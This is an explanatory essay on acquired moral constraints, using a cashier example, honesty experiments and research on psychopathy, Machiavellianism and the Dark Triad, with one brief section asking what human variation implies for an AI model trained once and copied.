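# Psychopathy and individual variation in acquired moral constraints

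## What is an acquired moral constraint, and how is variation in one measured?

An acquired moral constraint is a learned disposition not to do certain things, even when doing them would benefit the person. Most people acquire constraints against harming, cheating and stealing, but the strength of these constraints varies, and a few people hardly acquire them at all. Psychologists have studied people in whom they are weak, often in research on psychopathy (a set of traits including callousness, lack of guilt, manipulativeness and poor restraint). Economists have measured what ordinary people do when cheating would earn them money.

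Suppose a customer in a small shop hands the cashier a fifty-euro note for twelve euros' worth of goods, thinking it is a twenty. He collects eight euros in change and heads for the door. No camera covers the till, the till will still balance if the cashier takes out the extra thirty euros, and the customer will never work out where his money went.

Four things could be true of this cashier. She may know the rule, and would say, if asked, that the thirty euros belong to the customer. She may care about it, so that keeping the money would trouble her. She may follow it today by calling him back. And she may be disposed to follow it whenever this happens, even when nobody could find out. She can easily have some of these without the others. A cashier can know the rule and feel nothing about it, or care and still keep the money in the week the rent is due. She can call customers back every day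 for a year because the owner stands behind her, and stop when the owner goes on holiday. Someone can also have the disposition without ever having had an occasion to show it, much as a glass is fragile before anybody drops it.

An acquired moral constraint is a disposition. Plato tested it with a story about a ring that makes its wearer invisible. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy/Justice 117*, he wanted to show that a truly just person would behave no worse with the ring on.

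### Constraint, preference, habit and fear

Psychologists call the process of acquiring a moral constraint internalisation. According to *The interplay of social identity and norm psychology*, it begins in early childhood and turns a norm into a goal in itself that motivates people regardless of other payoffs and sanctions. It also makes people less flexible, since a norm that has become part of someone's identity is very hard to change.

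The meaning of "moral" is more contested. *Differentiating Social and Moral Norms in Perceived Internalization* describes two ways to distinguish moral norms from social ones. Social domain theory separates conventions, such as dress codes, from moral norms, especially those about harm, which people see as harder to change and less dependent on the setting. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri instead defines a social norm as one that people follow to the extent that they believe others do. On her account, a cashier who returns an overpayment because everyone in the shop does so is following a social norm, whereas a moral constraint would hold even if all her colleagues kept the money.

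Economists often describe the same conduct as a preference. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) uses "moral preferences" for models in which following a norm is one of the things a person wants, and so enters the utility function (the formula that ranks a person's options) alongside money. In such a model, the cashier weighs her honesty against thirty euros. A constraint in the strict sense rules out the option before any weighing starts. An economist can reply that this is only a preference that it would take a very large sum of money to outweigh, and if nobody ever offers that sum, no observation will show which description is right. Real people probably fall somewhere between the two.

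The moral constraint against keeping someone else's money seems to grow stronger as the amount increases. If it were equally strong for every amount, larger sums should tempt more people. *Do customers return excessive change in a restaurant?* (Azar, Yosef and Bar-Eli, 2013) reports an experiment in which diners who paid in cash received either 10 or 40 shekels too much in change (about $3 or $12). Of 192 customers, 128 kept it, but those who received the larger sum were 17.4 percentage points more likely to give it back. When Prochazka et al. (2021) repeated the experiment with a preregistered plan, the difference was 21.7 points. Keeping 40 shekels may feel more like theft, or diners may imagine the waiter having to make up the loss.

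A moral constraint also differs from a habit. A cashier who has counted out exact change thousands of times may do so without thinking about right and wrong. Her honesty then depends partly on the routine, and may disappear if the routine changes. A constraint should carry over to situations she has never met, such as a bank error in her favour.

Fear of punishment contrasts most clearly with a moral constraint because it yields a definite prediction. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) traces the standard account to the economist Gary Becker, who argued in 1968 that a rational actor complies when the expected penalty (roughly its size multiplied by the chance of getting caught) exceeds the expected gain. The cashier has almost no chance of getting caught, so we would expect her to keep the money if only fear restrained her and to return it if she had a moral constraint.

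Guilt makes it harder to distinguish an acquired moral constraint from obedience under pressure. *Autonomy over authority*, which applies self-determination theory to obeying the law, contrasts acting from one's own values with acting under pressure, and it counts shame and guilt as pressure, a form of self-punishment. *Adultcentrism in the moral instruction of Di Zi Gui* describes a child who obeys to avoid guilt as living under internalized surveillance. Both fairly describe what guilt is like, but the cashier can feel it even in an empty shop. A disposition enforced by guilt therefore still holds there, which is enough to make it an acquired moral constraint, whether or not it is the best kind to have.

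### Why honest behaviour does not reveal its cause

People can behave the same way for different reasons, so their behavior alone may not reveal their motives. Kant illustrated this with a shopkeeper. In the philosopher Velleman's version, two shopkeepers both give correct change, but one wants to attract more customers, while the other would like to cheat and refrains solely because cheating is forbidden. *Parenting behaviors that shape child compliance* distinguishes willing compliance from coerced compliance, which aims at avoiding punishment or winning rewards, but notes that the intention behind a child's compliance can be hard to judge. In the restaurant studies, repeat customers returned the extra change more often than one-time customers, perhaps out of loyalty to the waiter or perhaps because they wanted to eat there again without embarrassment.

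Researchers can change the circumstances and see whether the behaviour continues. In *Why people follow rules*, Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025) removed the usual reasons for obedience. Participants, anonymous and alone at a screen, moved a circle past a red traffic light to a finishing line. They started with 20 units of money and lost one every second. The instructions said that the rule was to wait for green, but that anyone could go through the red light and earn more. Waiting cost about half the money, while going through the red light hurt nobody and carried no penalty.

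Without a comprehension check, 70.0% of participants waited, compared with 57.8% of those who first had to answer questions about how the payments worked. Some of the waiting in the first group was therefore probably due to inattention, which can't be distinguished from principle in the raw data. More than half still waited after the check, possibly because they respected the rule itself or because they wanted to do what others do or expect. To separate these motives, Gächter and colleagues asked a further group what they would do if various percentages of other people followed the rule, and another group what they would do if various percentages disapproved of breaking it. Someone who waits at every percentage is the closest the design comes to identifying a person with an unconditional constraint.

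The traffic-light task is only the closest available measure of an acquired moral constraint, because waiting at a pretend traffic light is not a moral matter. A person could follow arbitrary instructions scrupulously and still be careless with other people's money.

### Average, spread and tail

Suppose ten cashiers in one shop each receive 100 overpayments in a year that nobody else notices. Two of them keep 4, six keep 5 and two keep 6, so the average is 5. In a second shop, nine cashiers keep none and the tenth keeps 50. The average is again 5, but the cashiers in the second shop differ much more from one another.

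The two shops differ in their standard deviation, which measures how far individuals typically lie from the average. To calculate it, we square each person's distance from the average, average the squares and take the square root. The result is about 0.6 for the first shop and 15 for the second. The tail of a distribution is the small share that lies far from its average. In the second shop, the tail is the one person who does all the stealing, three standard deviations above the average.

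Many human traits, such as height, roughly follow a bell curve, on which only about one case in 740 lies more than three standard deviations above the average. In the second shop, the proportion is one in ten. The average and standard deviation therefore do not determine the size of the tail unless the shape of the curve is also known, and for serious wrongdoing the tail is usually what matters.

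### Failures per person and per occasion

A failure rate is the share of cases in which a constraint does not hold, and it means little unless we know what the cases are. Suppose a chain has 1,000 cashiers, and each receives 100 unseen overpayments. If 1% of the cashiers always cheat, ten people keep 100 overpayments each. If all the cashiers cheat 1% of the time, a thousand people keep one each. Either way, the chain loses 1,000 of the 100,000 overpayments, and its accounts look the same.

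In one chain the owner can end the problem by dismissing ten people, but in the other the owner has to change the tills, because anyone hired to replace dismissed staff will presumably be like everybody else.

Watching each cashier once does not help, since about ten will cheat in either chain. Watching twice does. Where a fixed 1% always cheat, the same ten cheat again. Where everyone cheats 1% of the time, about ten others do, and the expected number who cheat on both occasions is a tenth of a person. To learn which kind of failure they are looking at, then, researchers have to observe the same people repeatedly, and many well-known honesty studies do not. The finding that 128 of 192 diners kept the change fits a world in which two-thirds of people are keepers, and also one in which everybody keeps it two times out of three. (In the replication 70% of customers gave the money back, which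 is a warning against treating any such figure as the honesty of people in general.)

The repeated observations that exist suggest that a good part of the variation is between people. Conrads, Ebeling and Lotz (2015), in *(Dis-)honesty*, checked sellers of loose candy, who charge by weight, and found only a few cases of overcharging, particularly where the buyer could not see the scales. Many sellers were honest sale after sale. Gächter and colleagues also cite an experiment in which the same people faced a costly rule twice, a month apart. The rule was followed by 60.8% the first time and 62.2% the second, and individuals' tendencies were also stable.

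### How researchers measure it

The standard way to assess psychopathy in prisons is a clinical interview, in which a trained assessor questions someone at length, usually reads their file as well, and scores a list of traits. An interview can pick up things a questionnaire would miss, such as when someone describes a terrible act without emotion. Its main weakness is that the score depends on one professional's judgement of someone who may be good at manipulating it, so the file is an important check on what the person says.

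Self-report questionnaires are far cheaper and can reach thousands of people who have never been in prison. But anyone willing to lie for gain can also lie on the form. Honest respondents may be wrong too, because what people expect to do with money that is not theirs can differ a good deal from what they do when they receive it.

Asking someone else avoids the problem of self-flattery. In *Kindergarten children's attachment security, inhibitory control, and the internalization of rules*, mothers rated their children on a seven-point scale for items such as whether the child rarely repeats forbidden behaviour "even if adult is not present". That item describes the disposition in question, but a mother can rarely observe what her child does when no adult is present. The mothers' ratings were consistent across the 20 items on behaviour (a reliability coefficient of 0.87, where 1 is the maximum),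 but this doesn't show that they were accurate.

Experiments record conduct directly. Their main weakness is that people may behave differently in a small game than in the rest of life, so the valuable studies compare the two. *Measuring honesty and explaining adulteration in naturally occurring markets* did this with milkmen in India. After the milkmen took part in an experiment on dishonesty, the researchers tested their milk and found that those who had behaved dishonestly in it had added significantly more water. Other researchers run their experiments in everyday settings. In *Civic honesty around the globe*, Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues handed in more than 17,000 "lost" wallets at institutions in 40 countries and counted how many recipients contacted the owner. In virtually every country, recipients contacted the owner more often when the wallet held more money, which neither laypeople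 nor professional economists had predicted. Such a study provides a lot of information about populations but very little about any one person, because it observes each person only once.

Criminal records cover years of real behaviour with real victims. But they contain only what the police found out and the courts acted on, so they miss, for example, a cashier who keeps thirty euros and is never caught. A person's record therefore depends on their luck, their skill at avoiding detection and how closely the police watch their neighbourhood, as well as on their conduct.

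### From people to copies

A trained artificial intelligence (AI) model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights. A training run is the complete process that adjusts these weights and ends with one fixed set. A copy is one running instance of the finished model. Jason Clinton of the AI company Anthropic, quoted in Willison (2024), said that the file for Anthropic's model Claude never changes and that every server loads the same one. Copies differ in their context, which is everything they have to work on (instructions, task, documents and messages), and there is some randomness in how they pick words.

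Anthropic wants Claude to treat a few prohibitions, such as the one on helping to build weapons of mass destruction, as boundaries that it does not weigh against anything else, which is close to a constraint in the strict sense above. The company also warns that Claude can repeat an error across conversations. A thousand cashiers were each brought up separately, so whatever went wrong in one upbringing mostly affected one cashier, whereas a thousand copies of Claude share the same training. What does the variation in human outcomes suggest about a mind that is trained once and then copied?

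## What are psychopathy and Machiavellianism, and how common are they?

Psychologists study people with very weak moral constraints mainly under two headings, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a cynical, calculating readiness to manipulate others for one's own ends). Both are personality traits, so a person can have either without a criminal record, and most prisoners do not score high enough to count as psychopaths. Published estimates of the share of adults with psychopathy range from about 0.6% to 4.5%, largely because researchers have measured different things in different groups.

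### From Cleckley to Hare's checklist

*Operationalizing the Triarchic Conceptualization of Psychopathy* (Patrick, 2010) traces the concept of psychopathy to the French physician Philippe Pinel. He used the term *manie sans délire*, or madness without delirium, for the condition of people who reason normally but behave outrageously.

The American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley gave the concept of psychopathy its modern form in *The Mask of Sanity* (1941). The people he described were charming, seemed intelligent, had no delusions and were unusually free of nervousness. They also felt no remorse or shame, could not love anyone and had no plan for their lives. Cleckley did not make crime part of the definition. He thought that many criminals were not psychopaths, and that some psychopaths would lie and let people down without ever committing a crime.

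The Canadian psychologist Robert Hare developed a measure based on this description. His revised Psychopathy Checklist, published in 1991, has 20 items. After the interview, the assessor gives each item 0, 1 or 2 points, so totals run from 0 to 40. The usual cut-off for psychopathy is 30. Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues (2022) point out in *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* that a person reaches this score if 15 of the 20 items fully apply.

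Eighteen of the items fall into four groups, called facets. The interpersonal facet covers glib charm, grandiosity, lying and conning people. The affective facet covers lack of remorse, shallow feeling, callousness and refusing to accept responsibility. The lifestyle facet includes impulsiveness, irresponsibility and living off others. The antisocial facet covers poor self-control, early behaviour problems, juvenile delinquency, breaking the terms of release and committing many kinds of crime. The other two items, on promiscuity and short marriages, count only towards the total score.

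The affective facet is the closest to a missing moral constraint, and its four items are worth eight points, so someone could score zero on all of them and still reach 32. Such a person would be rare, because people who score high on one facet tend to score high on the others, but the total alone does not show that someone lacks guilt. Hare himself argued in a 2016 paper with Jones, cited by Sanz-García and colleagues, that any procedure for identifying psychopathy should look for high scores on every factor.

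The checklist also gives crime more weight than Cleckley did, probably because Hare developed it in prisons. Keanan Joyner, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Anne Brice that people from advantaged groups are less likely to get caught, which lowers their scores. Checklist scores, like criminal records, therefore depend partly on who gets caught.

### Antisocial personality disorder

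Psychopathy is not a separate diagnosis in the DSM-5, the American handbook of mental disorders. The nearest diagnosis is antisocial personality disorder, which is based mostly on behaviour such as breaking the law, lying and fighting. It also requires evidence of conduct disorder (serious childhood misbehaviour such as setting fires) before age 15. Gillespie, Jones and Garofalo write in *Psychopathy and dangerousness* that psychopathy originally inspired these criteria, but that the criteria have since shifted towards a narrower set of traits and observable behaviours.

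A person can easily have antisocial personality disorder without the affective traits of psychopathy, or the reverse. A hot-tempered man who has been getting into fights since he was twelve, and lies awake ashamed after each one, may well qualify for the disorder while scoring low on the affective facet. An embezzler who feels little or no guilt does not qualify if he behaved perfectly at school.

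The DSM-5 also contains an alternative model that is closer to Cleckley's description of psychopathy. It requires at least six of seven traits, among them callousness, deceitfulness and impulsivity. A psychopathic variant adds low anxiety, little social withdrawal and a strong need for attention.

### Does boldness belong?

Patrick, Fowles and Krueger (2009), in *Triarchic conceptualization of psychopathy*, proposed that psychopathy consists of three traits that can be measured separately. Boldness is social confidence, calm under stress and a taste for risk. Meanness is a lack of empathy, contempt for others and a readiness to exploit them. Disinhibition is impulsiveness and weak restraint. They treated criminal behaviour as a possible result of psychopathy, not as part of it.

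Researchers agree fairly well that meanness and disinhibition are part of psychopathy, but they have argued over boldness for more than a decade. Its defenders can cite Cleckley, who described psychopaths as charming and hardly ever nervous. Joyner adds that early researchers noticed a subgroup of antisocial people who rarely sought help and had a much lower risk of suicide than others with mental disorders. Boldness would explain both observations and distinguish psychopaths from people who are only impulsive and aggressive.

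The objection is that boldness often does people good. *Associations between triarchic traits and mental health symptoms* reports that bolder people were in better spirits and had fewer symptoms of distress and fear, although they also had more problems with drugs and antisocial behaviour. Boldness also fits poorly with the other traits, which makes psychopathy look more like a list of traits than a syndrome. In *As Far as the Eye Can See*, a study of pupil responses to emotional material, meanness correlated with disinhibition at 0.53 and with boldness at 0.43 (on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Boldness and disinhibition correlated at only 0.14, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

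In 2025 Marcus and colleagues tried to settle the matter with a new 21-item scale for boldness as it appears in psychopathy. A commentary, *From Controversy to Confusion*, objects that the scale overlaps with measures of antagonism. This problem is hard to avoid, because boldness has little to do with psychopathy if the questions describe harmless courage, but questions that describe a nasty kind of courage may be measuring meanness.

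Fear and moral constraint might both stop somebody from stealing, and boldness seems to weaken only fear. A fearless cashier with a strong conscience still gives the thirty euros back, but one with a weak conscience has nothing to stop her from keeping them. This may be why boldness can look admirable in one person and dangerous in another.

### Machiavellianism and the Dark Triad

The study of Machiavellianism began with a questionnaire that the American psychologists Richard Christie and Florence Geis presented in *Studies in Machiavellianism* (1970). They asked people how far they agreed with statements from Niccolò Machiavelli's writings and others written in the same spirit. One statement was advice to tell people what they want to hear. High scorers think poorly of human nature, see little wrong with manipulation and care little for conventional morality.

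Christie and Geis also watched how high scorers behaved. In one game, three players sat around ten one-dollar bills, which would go to any two of them who agreed on how to split the money. The third player got nothing, and players could switch partners until a deal was final. High scorers took more than half the money on average.

In theory, Machiavellians differ from psychopaths in being patient. A Machiavellian cashier might return every overpayment for a year to earn the owner's trust and then rob the safe, whereas a highly disinhibited cashier would pocket the first fifty-euro note. But questionnaires do not measure this difference well. When Joshua Miller and colleagues compared the two traits in 2017, people who scored high on Machiavellianism had almost the same personality profile as those who scored high on psychopathy, including the poor self-control that would undermine a real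 schemer. Studies presented as being about Machiavellianism may therefore often be about psychopathy.

In 2002 the psychologists Delroy Paulhus and Kevin Williams grouped psychopathy and Machiavellianism with narcissism (grandiosity, entitlement and a craving for admiration) and called them the Dark Triad. They meant levels of these traits found in ordinary people, not clinical disorders, and they concluded that the three overlap but are distinct. The name caught on, but it has critics. Borráz-León, Rantala and Jonason (2025) defend the word "dark", saying that critics who call it stigmatizing and sensationalistic offer no scientific evidence. A rejoinder, *The ‘Dark Triad’ may be popular, but more importantly, it is irresponsible*, calls the word moralizing and replaceable.

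Morten Moshagen, Benjamin Hilbig and Ingo Zettler went further in *The Dark Core of Personality* (2018), where they argued that these traits are versions of a single underlying disposition, the dark factor or D. They define D as a tendency to pursue one's own benefit while ignoring, accepting or even seeking harm to others, together with beliefs that justify doing so. The idea resembles general intelligence, which psychologists infer because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others.

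Moshagen and colleagues gave questionnaires on nine traits, including the Dark Triad, sadism, spitefulness and egoism, to more than 2,500 people across four studies. People who scored high on one trait tended to score high on the others, and one general factor accounted for much of this overlap. Changing which questions were used to measure the factor made little difference. We would expect this if all nine questionnaires measured the same thing.

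However, any set of questionnaires that all correlate positively will produce a general factor, even if the overlap has many small causes, so finding one does not prove a single cause. Colin Vize and colleagues (2020) also objected that the core of the Dark Triad looks like the low end of agreeableness, one of the five broad dimensions psychologists use to describe ordinary personality. If they are right, D is a real trait, but one that psychologists had already described.

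Both sides accept that some people are much more willing than others to gain at someone else's expense, and that this willingness shows up across many questionnaires. They disagree about whether it needs its own name. This willingness also does not cover impulsivity, which can lead a person to break rules without wanting to take advantage of anyone.

### A separate kind of person, or the end of a scale?

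The Psychopathy Checklist has a cut-off of 30, but a cut-off can be drawn on any scale. It does not show that psychopathy is something a person either has or doesn't have, like pregnancy, rather than a matter of degree, like temperature.

Taxometric studies test whether people with a trait form a distinct category or the trait varies along a continuum. Suppose we measure callousness, lying and impulsiveness in a thousand prisoners, divide them into slices by callousness, and check how strongly lying and impulsiveness are correlated within each slice. If psychopaths are a separate kind of person, the least callous slices should contain almost no psychopaths and the most callous almost nobody else, so the two traits should be nearly unrelated there. The middle slices should contain both kinds of prisoner. Anyone in them who lies a great deal is probably a psychopath and therefore probably impulsive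 too, so the correlation should be strong. A correlation that peaks in the middle slices indicates a category, and one that stays fairly flat across slices suggests a continuum.

An early study by Grant Harris, Marnie Rice and Vernon Quinsey (1994) found signs that psychopaths form a distinct category among patients in a Canadian secure hospital, chiefly in the items about childhood misconduct. Most later work suggests that psychopathy is a continuum. Gillespie and colleagues draw this conclusion from studies by Edens and others (2006) and by Guay and others (2007), and the prevalence review below interprets the literature the same way. The studies cannot exclude a very small category that the measures are too blunt to detect. But as far as anyone has shown, the most psychopathic prisoners have the same traits as other people, to a greater degree.

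If that is right, the number of psychopaths depends on where the cut-off is set, just as the number of tall people does.

### How common is psychopathy?

The 4.5% figure comes from *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (2021), which combined 16 samples totaling 11,497 adults from seven countries. Rates in the samples ranged from 0% to 21%, and the combined figure has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6% to 7.9%. The rate was 1.2% when measured with the Hare checklist or one of its versions, and 5.4% with other instruments, mostly self-report questionnaires.

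But 4.5% is not a good estimate for the general public, because only six of the 16 samples came from the community. Seven were of university students, and three were of people in organisations, such as managers and advertising staff. The rate was 1.9% in the community samples, 8.1% among students and 12.9% in the organisations, though the three organisational samples included only 668 people in total. When the analysis considered the instrument and the kind of sample together, the kind of sample still had a clear effect, while the effect of the instrument narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of the gap between 1.2% and 5.4% may therefore come from who was tested. In the smaller set of studies that allowed a comparison, the rate was 7.9% among men and 2.9% among women.

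A household survey avoids relying on whoever is easy to recruit. The British study *Prevalence and correlates of psychopathic traits in the household population* (2009) assessed 638 people aged 16 to 74 in England, Wales and Scotland with a 12-item screening version of the checklist. After weighting, 0.6% reached the cut-off (confidence interval 0.2% to 1.6%), which is about four people in a sample of that size. The cut-off was 13 points, which researchers who work with prisoners normally use for possible or "subclinical" psychopathy. They reserve 18 for psychopathy proper, and using that stricter threshold could only have lowered the figure.

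Sanz-García and colleagues got a similar result in Spain with a different method. They gave 682 adults a general personality questionnaire and used its traits to represent four models of psychopathy, including Hare's and the triarchic one. Across six definitions, around 0.55% counted as clinical psychopaths and 1.65% as subclinical. The agreement between definitions is reassuring, but the rates are low partly because of the scoring rules. A trait counted only if the person was at least one standard deviation from the average in the relevant direction, which on a bell curve is true of about 16% of people, and a clinical case generally needed three-quarters of the listed traits. Few people would meet that standard for any long list of traits.

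In the United States, Berluti, Ploe and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence and Correlates of Psychopathy in the General Population*, gave the triarchic questionnaire to 289 adults chosen to match the country's demographic make-up. Total scores followed a bell curve, as we would expect of a trait that everyone has to some degree. Boldness and disinhibition were associated with criminal behaviour, but meanness was not. This is some evidence against the view that boldness is irrelevant to psychopathy. However, the sample is too small for us to learn much about people at the extreme, since at the British rate it would include only about two psychopaths.

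Rates are far higher in prison than among the public. In the North American samples used to set norms for the checklist, 15.7% of male prisoners and 10.3% of female prisoners scored 30 or more. Some of this difference arises because prisoners score points for the crimes that put them in prison.

### What a cut-off does

If psychopathy scores followed a perfect bell curve, a cut-off 1.70 standard deviations above the average would pick out 4.5% of people, a cut-off at 2.26 would pick out 1.2%, and one at 2.51 would pick out 0.6%. Researchers could therefore get all three prevalence figures from the same population by using different cut-offs.

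On the same curve, a small change in the average can greatly change the share of people in the tail. If everyone in the city became more psychopathic by a fifth of a standard deviation, hardly anybody would notice a difference in the typical person. But the share above the strictest cut-off would rise from 0.6% to about 1.0%, an increase of more than 70%.

This is only an illustration, because checklist scores in the general public are skewed. Most people score at or near zero and a few score much higher, as expected when many items describe things like serious crime. Coid and Yang (2008), in *The distribution of psychopathy among a household population*, modelled the British scores with a mixture of Poisson distributions, which suit counts that cluster at the low end. Berluti and colleagues found a bell curve using a questionnaire with a different mix of questions. So the shape of the distribution,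 like the prevalence, depends partly on the instrument.

### The case against the diagnosis

Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, who teaches philosophy and forensic science at the University of Toronto, questions the concept of psychopathy itself, not just the cut-offs. In *Psychopathy Unmasked*, Larsen (2025) reviews research from 1980 to 2024 on five common claims about psychopaths, including that they are especially dangerous and have abnormal brains. He concludes that the evidence either fails to support these claims or refutes them, and he calls psychopathy a "zombie idea", scientifically dead but still attracting new researchers.

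In The Marshall Project's *Have We Been Wrong About ‘Psychopaths’?* (2025), Larsen's main objection to the checklist concerns its validity, meaning whether the score measures what people think it does. He grants that different researchers who use the checklist on the same person often get the same result, but this agreement doesn't show that the score is valid.

Some of Larsen's examples are damning. The belief that treatment makes psychopaths worse comes largely from a 1992 study of a Canadian institution. According to Larsen, the "treatment" there included stripping patients naked, shutting them in a closet for days and giving them large doses of hallucinogens. He also says that more than a hundred brain-imaging studies have found no consistent pattern, and that most of them did not properly control for head injuries, drug use and the effects of solitary confinement.

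Larsen and three colleagues reviewed 66 studies of empathy in 5,711 people assessed with versions of the checklist. In 89% of the tests, people with psychopathic traits did not show less empathy than others. The psychologist Ava Green responds in *Why we may be looking at psychopathy all wrong* that the tests were too narrow. Many asked people to name the emotion in a photograph of a face, and a person can recognise distress without caring about it. Someone might also have ordinary empathy and suppress it when it gets in the way.

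Counting failed tests is a crude method, because small studies often miss real differences. These studies averaged about 87 people each. With two equal groups, a study of that size would miss a moderate difference of 0.4 standard deviations a little more than half the time. But then nearly half the tests should have detected it, and only 11% did. So on these particular tests, the deficit is probably small if it exists at all. Green's explanation could still be right, but researchers would need to show the missing concern with better tests, and until they do, "psychopaths lack empathy" is a description of how such people strike their assessors. (Whether they lack moral knowledge or moral concern is a separate question with its own experiments.)

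Larsen's case is weaker on dangerousness. Gillespie and colleagues combined 17 results from ten earlier meta-analyses, covering some 77,000 people, and found a correlation of 0.284 between psychopathy and measures of violence, aggression and reoffending. If psychopathy and dangerousness both followed bell curves, 59% of people with above-average psychopathy would be above average in dangerousness, compared with 41% of people below average in psychopathy. That difference is modest, but it is larger at high levels of psychopathy. Someone 2.5 standard deviations above the average would have about a 16% chance of being among the most dangerous 5% of people, more than three times the normal risk.

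Both sides can find some support in these numbers. Larsen claims that people with the diagnosis are not much more violent than *other offenders*, whereas Gillespie and colleagues also included members of the public. The relationship was weaker when clinicians rated people than when people rated themselves. A measure that gives points for past crimes will also predict future crimes to some extent, whatever it captures about character. Still, a correlation of this size across so many people is hard to reconcile with the claim that the concept is scientifically dead.

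Henry Richards, a forensic psychologist whom The Marshall Project also interviewed, objects that Larsen offers no convincing alternative explanation of why a small number of people commit so many crimes. The objection is fair, but the lack of a better theory is a poor reason to use a bad one in court.

The argument matters most in court. In the United States, assessments with the checklist have influenced decisions on parole and the death penalty, and Larsen wants courts to stop using them. The evidence that psychopathy is a continuum supports his case against their use in court more than it undermines the concept itself. Researchers can study how callousness varies across the whole range of scores without calling anyone a psychopath. But a parole board that hears the word will probably imagine a different kind of human being, and the taxometric studies provide no evidence that people who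 score 30 or more are different in kind.

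## Do psychopathic people lack moral knowledge, moral concern or self-control?

Suppose the cashier who keeps the thirty euros has strong psychopathic traits. She may not understand that keeping the money is wrong, or she may understand and not care. Or she may care a little, but pocket the money before that concern can stop her. Psychologists have defended all three explanations of psychopathic wrongdoing, and each leads to a different prediction.

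If psychopathic people lack moral knowledge, they should give unusual answers to moral questions even when nothing is at stake. If they lack concern, they should answer much as others do but react weakly to other people's suffering. If they lack self-control, they should make mistakes whenever they could gain a reward, even in tasks unrelated to morality where the mistakes harm them.

### Telling a moral rule from a convention

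The best-known test of moral knowledge is the moral/conventional task, which psychologists first used with children. A child hears about one pupil who talks in class and another who pulls someone's hair, and then says whether each act would be all right if the teacher allowed it. Levy (2014) reports in *Psychopaths and blame* that children as young as three reliably say the talking would be all right and the hair-pulling would not. They treat the rule against talking as a convention that depends on the teacher's authority, and the rule against hair-pulling as one that no teacher can cancel.

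In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave the task to ten psychopathic offenders and ten other offenders. The psychopathic group largely failed to draw the distinction. They tended to say that breaking a mere convention was wrong even if someone in authority allowed it. This was surprising because someone with no grasp of morality might be expected to make the opposite error, and say that hitting is fine once the person in charge permits it.

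The prisoners may have been unable to tell the two kinds of rule apart, or they may have thought that condemning everything would make a better impression. The original task cannot separate these possibilities. Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, also question the result because the scenarios were written for children and because young people with psychopathic traits made the opposite mistake from adults, calling most of the acts permissible. It is hard to see how the same missing knowledge would produce both errors.

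In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) asked 109 imprisoned offenders, with varying degrees of psychopathy, to distinguish acts that were morally wrong from acts that only broke a convention. The task did not let them label every act morally wrong. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the offenders did. The researchers concluded that there is not enough evidence to say that psychopathic people cannot know what is morally wrong.

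Levy objects that this version may not measure moral understanding. Performance depended partly on IQ, so an intelligent offender could perhaps work out which acts other people call moral without understanding why the distinction matters, much as someone with no ear for music can learn which composers are supposed to be great. Offenders with high scores on the affective facet of the Psychopathy Checklist did worse. This is a problem for anyone who thinks the question is closed, but it is a secondary result from one study, and total scores on the checklist did not predict performance.

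### Moral dilemmas and moral reasoning

*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants that tested moral judgement in other ways. Some used dilemmas, such as whether to push a heavy man off a footbridge to stop a train that would otherwise kill five people. Others followed the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, whose scheme ranks the reasons people give, placing appeals to universal principles above appeals to self-interest.

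Psychopathy correlated with abnormal answers at 0.14 (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.22). The correlation was 0.16 for dilemmas and 0.10 for reasoning, but the one for reasoning was not statistically distinguishable from zero. If both measures followed bell curves, a correlation of 0.14 would mean that 54% of people with above-average psychopathy gave more abnormal answers than average, compared with 46% of everyone else.

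Even this may be an overestimate. The average was 0.18 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The figure for dilemmas also depends on treating willingness to push the man as the abnormal answer, although a utilitarian, who judges acts by their consequences, would call it the right one.

Correlations varied widely across the individual studies, from about −0.4 to 0.67. *Rational, emotional, or both?* offers a possible reason. It found that the four facets of the checklist had contrasting relationships with moral decisions, so opposing tendencies may partly cancel out in a total score. Marshall and colleagues found little sign of this, but few of their studies reported the facets separately.

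These results weaken a legal argument made by some scholars, including Levy in 2008, that psychopathic offenders are not fully responsible for their crimes because they do not understand morality. Marshall and colleagues doubt that the evidence supports this argument. A small average difference in how people answer hypothetical questions is far from an inability to tell right from wrong.

### How distress might teach restraint

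Blair's own theory starts with an emotional response to other people's distress. Many social animals stop attacking when their opponent submits, and Blair proposed that distress has a similar effect on humans. Metapsychology's review of *The Psychopath* describes this as an innate mechanism that makes distress in other members of one's species unpleasant to perceive.

*Neurobiological basis of psychopathy* explains how someone could learn from that unpleasantness. Suppose a small boy hits his sister and she cries. He dislikes the sound without being taught to, so her crying punishes him as touching a hot stove would. After several times, he connects hitting with the unpleasant feeling, and the thought of hitting her begins to put him off. He has now acquired a moral constraint, and holds back even when no adult is in the room. Talking in class makes nobody cry, so he never develops the same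 aversion to it. This would explain why children come to see the rule against talking in class as a different kind of rule from the one against hitting.

If a boy hits his sister and her crying does not bother him, he does not learn that hitting is wrong because it hurts her. He can still learn that hitting is against the rules, because his parents tell him so and send him to his room. But this only teaches him how his parents react to hitting, which gives him no reason to hold back when they are out.

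Several findings fit Blair's theory. Glenn et al. cite evidence that psychopathic people have weaker bodily reactions to signs of distress in others. In a separate analysis of how much weight people say they give to various moral concerns, Marshall and colleagues found that psychopathy correlated at −0.26 with concern about harm, −0.17 with concern about fairness and −0.07 with loyalty to one's group. The theory predicts that order, although the correlation with harm was not significantly stronger than the others. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) found that psychopathic offenders were more willing than other offenders to excuse people who cause harm by accident, and suggested that psychopathic offenders fail to appreciate what the victim goes through.

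Cardinale and Marsh (2015), in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, argue that the usual dilemmas are the wrong test because a person can reason about trains and footbridges without picturing anyone's suffering. When they separated judgements about causing emotional distress from judgements about causing physical harm, they found that psychopathy did make a difference to people's judgements, especially when the victim would be afraid.

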